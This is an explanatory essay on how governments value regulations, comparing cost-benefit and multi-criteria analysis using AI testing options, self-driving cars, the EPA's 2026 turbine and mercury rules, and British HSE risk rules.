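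British officials give the methods the opposite roles. Under the 2024 guidance, they may use multi-criteria analysis to narrow a long list of options, but must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis on the shortlist.

### Self-driving cars

One of the fuller applications to AI concerns self-driving cars. Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a rational and ethical sociotechnical system of autonomous vehicles*, asked 19 experts in fields such as engineering, philosophy and public policy to assess four futures for the United States. The study used the Delphi method and a one-day workshop in February 2020. The experts rated and weighted 13 possible harms, from deaths to drivers' lost jobs, and eight possible benefits.

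| Future | Result |
|---|---|
| No self-driving cars | Most harm |
| Self-driving cars without regulation | Less harm than the status quo, but more than with regulation |
| Regulated, with private ownership allowed | Second best |
| Regulated, with commercial fleets only | Least harm and most benefit |

The finding that regulated self-driving cars would do less harm than ordinary ones is interesting, and nearly all the experts had similar views on which criteria mattered. The ranking of the regulated futures above the unregulated one is less informative than it looks, because a regulated future will do well almost by definition on two of the eight benefits, "ensuring oversight and accountability" and recognising proper roles for government. Oversight was also one of the two highest-scoring benefits, and none of the 21 criteria was specifically about the cost of regulation.

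Some criteria also overlapped: the harms included injuries to others and time lost in traffic jams, while the benefits included fewer injuries to pedestrians and fewer traffic jams. The experts gave each criterion points for importance, apparently without considering how much the worst and best futures differed on it, so the weights could be too high for criteria on which the futures hardly differ.

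Most of the 19 experts also co-wrote the study. Dubljevic and colleagues acknowledge that such a group doesn't represent society and describe their result as a prediction that only time can test. The exercise seems useful for finding out what informed people worry about, but it is weak evidence on how strictly a government should regulate.

### Choosing between AI systems

More recent work mostly helps organisations choose an AI system. *Operationalizing Pluralist AI Governance with the Integrated Axiology–MCDA Framework* (2026) compares two imaginary systems for diagnosing patients. On a scale from 1 to 4, they score as follows:

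| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 3 |
| Privacy | 2 | 4 |
| Fairness | 2 | 4 |

System B scores higher in four of five medical settings. System A scores higher only in emergency departments, by 3.4 to 3.3, because accuracy has a weight of 70% there. System A overtakes System B when the weight on accuracy passes about 67%.

The threshold is 67% because the systems differ by one point on accuracy and by two points on each of privacy and fairness, and the weights don't account for this. With swing weights, which do, the threshold would be 50%. The 67% therefore doesn't mean that accuracy must matter to a hospital twice as much as privacy and fairness combined before it should choose system A.

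The framework also treats values such as dignity, justice and privacy as limits that an option must respect before anyone adds up its scores. This step makes the framework distinctive and would answer the objection to unlimited trade-offs, but the diagnostic example leaves it out. The example sets no minimum for privacy or fairness and trades both against accuracy.

Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) go further and test the method itself. They rank ten simulated diagnostic models on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost, using five multi-criteria methods and four sets of weights. This is sensible because a hospital that gets the same winner from most of the methods can worry less about which method is right.

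For the master's thesis *Decoding Beyond the Algorithm*, Koster (2024) asked people at the consultancy PwC to weight criteria for comparing three systems that detect financial fraud. The choice, which was partly hypothetical, was between building a system and buying one. Each person picked the most and least important criteria and compared the others with those two, which takes fewer questions than comparing every pair. Building the system in-house ranked first. The participants had different priorities, so a company that asked only its developers might have reached a different result.

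### Frontier safety measures

Nobody appears to have published a full multi-criteria analysis of a safety measure for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission scored its options for the AI Act on several criteria, but it did not weight them, and the rules it assessed were for particular high-risk uses. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the suitability of multi-criteria analysis and similar techniques for frontier AI "remains largely untested", and they list the choice of method for such trade-offs as an open problem.

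AI companies instead use something like a system of minimum levels. They typically define capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that companies use these thresholds as a proxy for risk without measuring the likelihood or severity of harm, and that the thresholds are poorly suited to some harms, such as rights violations.

Older industries set limits on the risk itself. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In the invented decision, each person has a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of dying in the catastrophe, and option B reduces this to 1 in 125,000. Both figures fall between the nuclear limits, so the government couldn't decide whether to require tests from the limits alone and would still have to weigh lives against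 cost.

An ordinary multi-criteria analysis can also mislead a panel when the harm is rare and enormous, because it scores lives by the average number of deaths prevented. A panel member may picture 200 people saved every year instead of a small cut in the chance of a million deaths. The Government Analysis Function warns that the standard method doesn't measure people's attitude to risk. To measure it, the facilitator would have to ask panel members to choose between gambles.

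The analyst can at least check whether the choice holds under different forecasts. Ziosi and colleagues mention *robust decision making*, which tests each option across many possible futures and is common in planning for climate change and disasters. At the prices implied by the ministry panel's weights, option B beats option A if the ten-year chance of catastrophe without either measure is above about 0.25%.

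## Choosing a method and checking the result

The consumer panel chose option C. The finance ministry's panel chose option B, as would a cost-benefit analyst who counts only deaths. A government with all three results has to decide which method to rely on, and that depends on what each one tends to leave out.

### The case for money

A sum of money shows what a government gives up and allows comparisons between departments. Suppose the transport department can prevent deaths with crash barriers for $4 million each. The $2 billion for option B would then prevent 500 deaths on the roads instead of 200 from AI. A panel's scores don't allow this comparison, because 100 points for AI testing and 100 points for crash barriers come from different scales.

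Defenders of pricing also argue that officials will tend to ignore any benefit without a dollar figure, because costs nearly always have one. Ashford (1981), in *Alternatives to Cost-Benefit Analysis in Regulatory Decisions*, criticised the method but agreed that costs are easier to express in dollars than benefits. He added that the cost figures are not necessarily more reliable, because regulators get much of their data from the industries they regulate, and the estimates often ignore how companies learn to comply more cheaply. For example, some analysts predicted that a US limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a chemical used in plastics, would end the industry, but the actual effects were minimal.

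### When the EPA stopped pricing health

For decades, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated how many deaths and illnesses its air pollution rules would prevent, and what preventing them was worth. In January 2026, it gave neither estimate for its final rule on gas turbines, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026). The 2024 proposal had included an estimate of up to $670 million in health benefits, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule had no such figure because the agency would no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing ozone or fine particles.

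The EPA said its earlier dollar estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", especially as the air became cleaner and the remaining effects less certain. It would still count tons of pollution and describe the health effects in words. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering", a spokesperson said in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026). The agency promised to resume putting a dollar value on the health effects once its models were good enough, but gave no date.

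Critics replied that an uncertain benefit should be reported as a range, as the agency had done for years. For the 2024 turbine proposal, it took estimates of the risk of death from two studies, one of 1.6 million adults and one of 68.5 million older Americans, and gave separate low and high results. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the procedure.

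A decision may not need a precise estimate. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a stricter national limit on fine particles would bring net benefits of $22–46 billion in 2032, with compliance costs of $590 million. The benefits would still exceed the costs even if the low estimate were 30 times too high.

Another reply, made in Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, is that costs are uncertain too. The agency's analysis of the turbine rule supports this. EPA (2026) lacked data on what the required controls would cost for smaller turbines, so it used the cost of a different technology and published the result while acknowledging that it was probably too high. An agency that accepts rough estimates of costs has no good reason to reject rough estimates of benefits.

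It is less clear that officials ignored the benefits because those benefits had no price. The final rule cuts pollution by much less than the proposal would have, according to Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. But the law requires the agency to base these limits on the best proven technology, taking its cost into account, and not to weigh that cost against health benefits. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) notes that the 2024 proposal followed the same approach. Jeff Holmstead, a senior air pollution official under George W. Bush, told Axios that the agency had mostly used priced benefits to win support for its rules. He didn't expect the new policy to change any rule's outcome.

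If Holmstead is right, the dollar value mattered mainly to people outside the agency. The agency estimated that the final rule could reduce nitrogen oxide emissions by a total of about 765 tons by 2032 or increase them by about 220 tons. Hardly anyone knows whether 765 tons is a lot, but a reader who saw $670 million for the proposal and a figure near zero for the final rule would have known what was lost in the change.

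The agency has since applied the policy to repeals. In February 2026 it repealed stricter limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants, and it expected the repeal to save $69–78 million a year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *The EPA's MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits*. It put no dollar value on the health effects. At the $12 million VSL the agency has recently used, the savings justify the repeal only if it causes fewer than about six deaths a year, or fewer still if it also makes people ill. The agency could have published that threshold without claiming to know the number of deaths.

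In September the agency repealed greenhouse gas limits for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than twice the agency's estimated savings. This is better evidence for defenders of pricing, because putting a price on health as well as costs turns the repeal's apparent gain into an apparent loss. It still doesn't show that pricing health would have stopped the repeal.

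Health and environmental groups have challenged the turbine rule and the missing benefits in court (NRDC, *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life*). The oil and gas industry has challenged the rule too (Bloomberg Law, *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule*, 2026). The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. In June the same court refused to let the agency abandon the stricter limit on fine particles (Daly, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot*, 2026). That case concerned whether the agency should have considered costs and didn't address whether it may leave benefits unpriced.

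The law professor Caroline Cecot wants courts to insist on even-handed analysis. In The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat*, she argues that refusing to price large benefits "is not a neutral choice", because unpriced benefits count for less next to priced costs. But the duty to compare costs and benefits comes mainly from presidential orders, which courts don't enforce. The challengers will probably have to argue instead that the agency failed to consider an important part of the problem.

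The worry about false precision is much more reasonable for AI than for air pollution. Untested AI models have no equivalent of the study that followed 68.5 million people exposed to air pollution, and the 20% effect of option B is an assumption. But leaving the benefit blank would make option B look like $2 billion spent on nothing. An analyst can avoid this and still show the uncertainty by giving a range or a break-even figure.

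### Values with no common unit

The main objection in principle to a single scale is that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be measured in a common unit. People can still sometimes compare such values. Most can say that losing a friend is worse than losing an umbrella without converting both losses to the same unit.

A comparison needs what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a *covering value*, the respect in which one option is supposed to be better than another. Nobody can say whether testing is better than human review without specifying what it should be better at, because testing is better at preventing deaths and review is better at giving people a hearing. To choose between them, a government needs a value broad enough to cover both benefits, such as protecting citizens from harmful uses of AI. It then has to decide how much saving lives and giving hearings each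 contribute to that value.

Hirsch Hadorn objects that cost-benefit analysis replaces people's reasons with demand, and she uses Chang's idea to make this objection more precise. Cost-benefit analysis makes demand the covering value, but lives and fairness aren't parts of demand. They are parts of a multi-criteria score, because a panel builds the score from them.

She also remarks that a price on a human life doesn't entitle anyone to buy a person. Economists would agree, since the VSL is only a rate for small changes in risk. An analyst therefore can't use the figure to justify a company killing someone because it earned more than $14.2 million from the death.

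Fairness can conflict even with saving the most lives. Ashford imagines a ban on asbestos in brake linings that makes brakes work less well, so that more people die on the roads than are saved in asbestos factories. He thinks fairness might still justify the ban, because the workers are a small group facing a danger that others don't, and many can't easily leave. That is hard to accept, because the extra people killed on the roads didn't choose their danger either. But anyone who finds the choice difficult already thinks that something besides the number of deaths matters.

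Nussbaum makes a different objection in *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000). She distinguishes the question of what to do from the question of whether any of the options is free of serious wrongdoing. Suppose the government spends $3 billion on further testing that prevents 300 deaths a year, and so can't afford human review. That may be the right decision, but a disabled person who loses a benefit through a software error and can't get anyone to look at the case still has a complaint against the government. We can't tell from a positive net benefit whether anyone has such a complaint.

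Nussbaum thinks the second question has practical consequences. A government that admits it has wronged someone may owe them help, and it has a reason to look for ways to avoid the same choice next time. Her example is the Indian state of Kerala, where poor families needed their children's earnings, so schools offered flexible hours that let the children work and still get an education. For option C, the equivalent might be a cheaper review limited to housing and benefits.

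Her argument doesn't help a minister choose between two options that both wrong someone, and she doesn't claim that it does. She also applies it only to basic entitlements, so a developer who has to pay for tests bears a cost but isn't wronged.

Sen's criticism, in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), is more sympathetic to the method. He accepts its core, which is to state values openly, judge policies by their consequences in a broad sense, and add up the gains and losses. He regards the rest of the usual practice as optional:

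| Usual assumption | What an analyst could do without it |
|---|---|
| The analyst can rank every pair of options | Leave some pairs unranked |
| The analyst knows the outcomes or their probabilities | Show how the result changes with different forecasts |
| Rights and motives have no value of their own | Count the violation of a right as a bad consequence |
| Freedom matters only for what people do with it | Value opportunities that people don't use |
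| Willingness to pay measures social value | Ask people what they think society should do |
| It is enough that winners could compensate losers | Check whether anyone actually compensates them |

The fifth row matters for option B. Someone might pay $50 a year for testing if everyone else paid too, but nothing if they had to pay alone. A survey that treats safety as something each person buys for themselves won't capture this.

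Sen called the fully market-based version of cost-benefit analysis "not so much a discipline as a daydream". But an analyst who drops all six assumptions gets something close to multi-criteria analysis and loses much of what makes cost-benefit analysis quick to use. Sen shows that analysts can add up gains and losses without market prices, but he doesn't supply the weights that would replace them.

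### Two tests for three measures

Hirsch Hadorn suggests choosing a method separately for each decision, using two tests. The first, *relevance*, is whether the method can represent what is at stake. The second, *practicability*, is whether people can carry it out with the data and time they have, and can understand the result.

Suppose a rule that makes sellers of AI coding tools fix known flaws within 30 days costs $50 million a year and prevents 2,000 thefts averaging $40,000 each, or $80 million in total. Cost-benefit analysis is relevant because the stakes are mostly financial, and practicable because insurers and police keep records of thefts. The customers who gain from the rule also pay for it through higher prices, and Cass Sunstein, a defender of the method, considers such cases easy. If the flaws also let attackers shut down hospitals, the analyst would have to include the resulting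 deaths and injuries.

Willingness to pay is a less relevant measure for a right of appeal against automated decisions, such as the one in option C, because it can miss what a hearing is worth to people who no longer expect one. A short table of indicators would be more relevant. It would show how many people know that a computer decided their case, how many can reach someone with the power to change the decision, how long they wait and how many decisions change. Gathering these figures is practicable, but they don't provide an overall judgement of the right of appeal.

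Hirsch Hadorn gives a real example of this kind of table. Researchers compared electric cars with petrol and diesel ones and kept the effects separate. With Europe's electricity supply at the time, electric cars did 10–24% less damage to the climate, but could do significantly more harm through toxic pollution and the use of metals. The comparison showed the trade-off, but not which car was better. For the right of appeal, a minister could read the indicators next to the cost of $100 per person. The government could also introduce the right in stages, starting with housing and benefits, and extend it if the indicators improve.

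A measure against extinction is the hardest of the three. Money can represent part of what is at stake, because each person alive today would pay to reduce the small risk they face, but not all of it. After an extinction there would be nobody to pay or receive compensation, so the Kaldor–Hicks test can't be applied. Ecologists make a related point about ecosystems near collapse, where people can lose things they need to live, and no amount of other goods can compensate for the loss.

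Scoring several criteria doesn't solve the practical problem either, since the score for lives depends on the same unknown probabilities. The most feasible calculation is probably a break-even figure for the deaths of people alive today. A government could publish it with indicators such as how often testers find dangerous abilities and how often developers fix them. Hirsch Hadorn thinks indicators suit the question of whether something needs to change and in what direction. A government is more likely to be able to answer that question about extinction risk than to find the best budget.

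### Rules that combine a floor with a price

Regulators can use prices for part of a decision and judgment for the rest. In Britain, a business must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A 1949 court case about coal mining, Edwards v. National Coal Board, established that a business may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has no formula for this, but it has rules of thumb. As a starting point, its nuclear inspectors expect a business to take a precaution that costs up to three times its benefit when workers are at risk. For the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

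HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. If a factor of ten is applied to that value, the company might have to spend about £93,000.

A business can't use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid a legal duty. It also can't use the analysis to justify departing from established good practice, unless its alternative is at least as effective.

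An AI regulator could build a similar floor. Suppose it bars any model that adds more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a catastrophe that kills a million people, and requires only good practice below 1 in 10 million:

| | Added chance per year | Expected deaths per year | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1 in 2,000 | 500 | Keep it off the market |
| Model Y | 1 in 20,000 | 50 | Follow good practice and add safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate |
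| Model Z | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | Follow good practice |

At $14.2 million per death, the risk from model X costs society $7.1 billion a year. If the model is worth $10 billion a year to its users, it passes a cost-benefit test, but the floor still keeps it off the market.

Suppose a safeguard for model Y costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk. It prevents 25 deaths, worth $355 million, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. A factor of ten raises the cost limit to $3.55 billion, so the developer has to adopt the safeguard anyway. A factor of two raises the limit to only $710 million, so the developer may refuse. The choice of factor can therefore matter more than the choice of VSL.

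HSE also tells businesses to count only their own costs. That rule would exclude government supervision and delays in users' access to new models, reducing option B's cost from $2 billion to $1.3 billion. Option B would then pass even at the US health department's low VSL of $6.6 million. The rule is sensible for judging a company's excuse for skipping a precaution, but a government deciding whether to pass a law should count everyone's costs.

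The floor is hard to apply because nobody can measure whether a model adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20,000. American regulators had a similar problem with toxic air pollution. A 1970 law required limits with an "ample margin of safety", but for many chemicals the only clearly safe amount seemed to be zero. By 1990 the EPA had issued only eight standards, according to Arnold & Porter. Congress then told it to start by requiring plants to match the best-controlled plants of the same type. A strict floor that nobody knows how to apply can protect people less than a more modest rule.

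An AI regulator could therefore define its floor by what testers can observe, such as whether a model still helps someone make a pathogen with the developer's safeguards in place. It could require other developers to match the most careful one, and it wouldn't need to estimate how many deaths this would prevent. That rule fails if even the most careful developer isn't careful enough.

A floor can also protect rights. If option C became law, a landlord couldn't refuse reviews by showing that they cost $100 per tenant and that tenants would pay only $60. But a legislature has to decide that the right belongs in the floor, and HSE's rules don't help with that decision.

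### A checklist for a finished valuation

Readers of a finished valuation rarely have the time or data to redo it. They can still learn a lot by asking the analyst seven questions:

| What to check | Question | A weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | What would happen without the measure? | "We assumed that no developer would test anything." |
| Evidence of effectiveness | Where does the reduction in risk come from? | "It is the figure in the proposal." |
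| Unpriced effects | What is missing from the total, and could it change the decision? | "We included everything that has a price." |
| Implied prices | What does the recommended option imply that a death prevented or a right is worth? | "We used weights, so there are no prices." |
| Double counting | Does any benefit appear under two names? | "We added public support to the value of lives saved." |
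| Weights | Who chose them, and who would have chosen differently? | "They reflect expert judgement." |
| Reversal | Which assumption would put another option first, and how far would it have to move? | "The result is robust." |

Baselines deserve extra scrutiny because they are easy to mistake for background. EPA assumed that companies would keep building as many gas turbines a year as in 2020–2024, but also noted that data centers were driving up demand. If companies build more, the rule will affect more pollution than the analysis shows.

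The question about weights also applies to cost-benefit analysis, because the analyst's discount rate is a weight on the future. That rate can decide the result when the benefits come late. Ashford calculated that at 7% a year, preventing one year of illness now counts as much as preventing nearly eight years of illness 30 years from now.

HSE offers a useful standard for the last question. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost above the limit but less than three times it is not convincing evidence against a precaution. The same caution applies to a measure that narrowly passes. Option B's estimated benefits exceed its cost by 42% at a VSL of $14.2 million, but if testing cuts the risk by 5% instead of 20%, the estimated benefits are four times too high.
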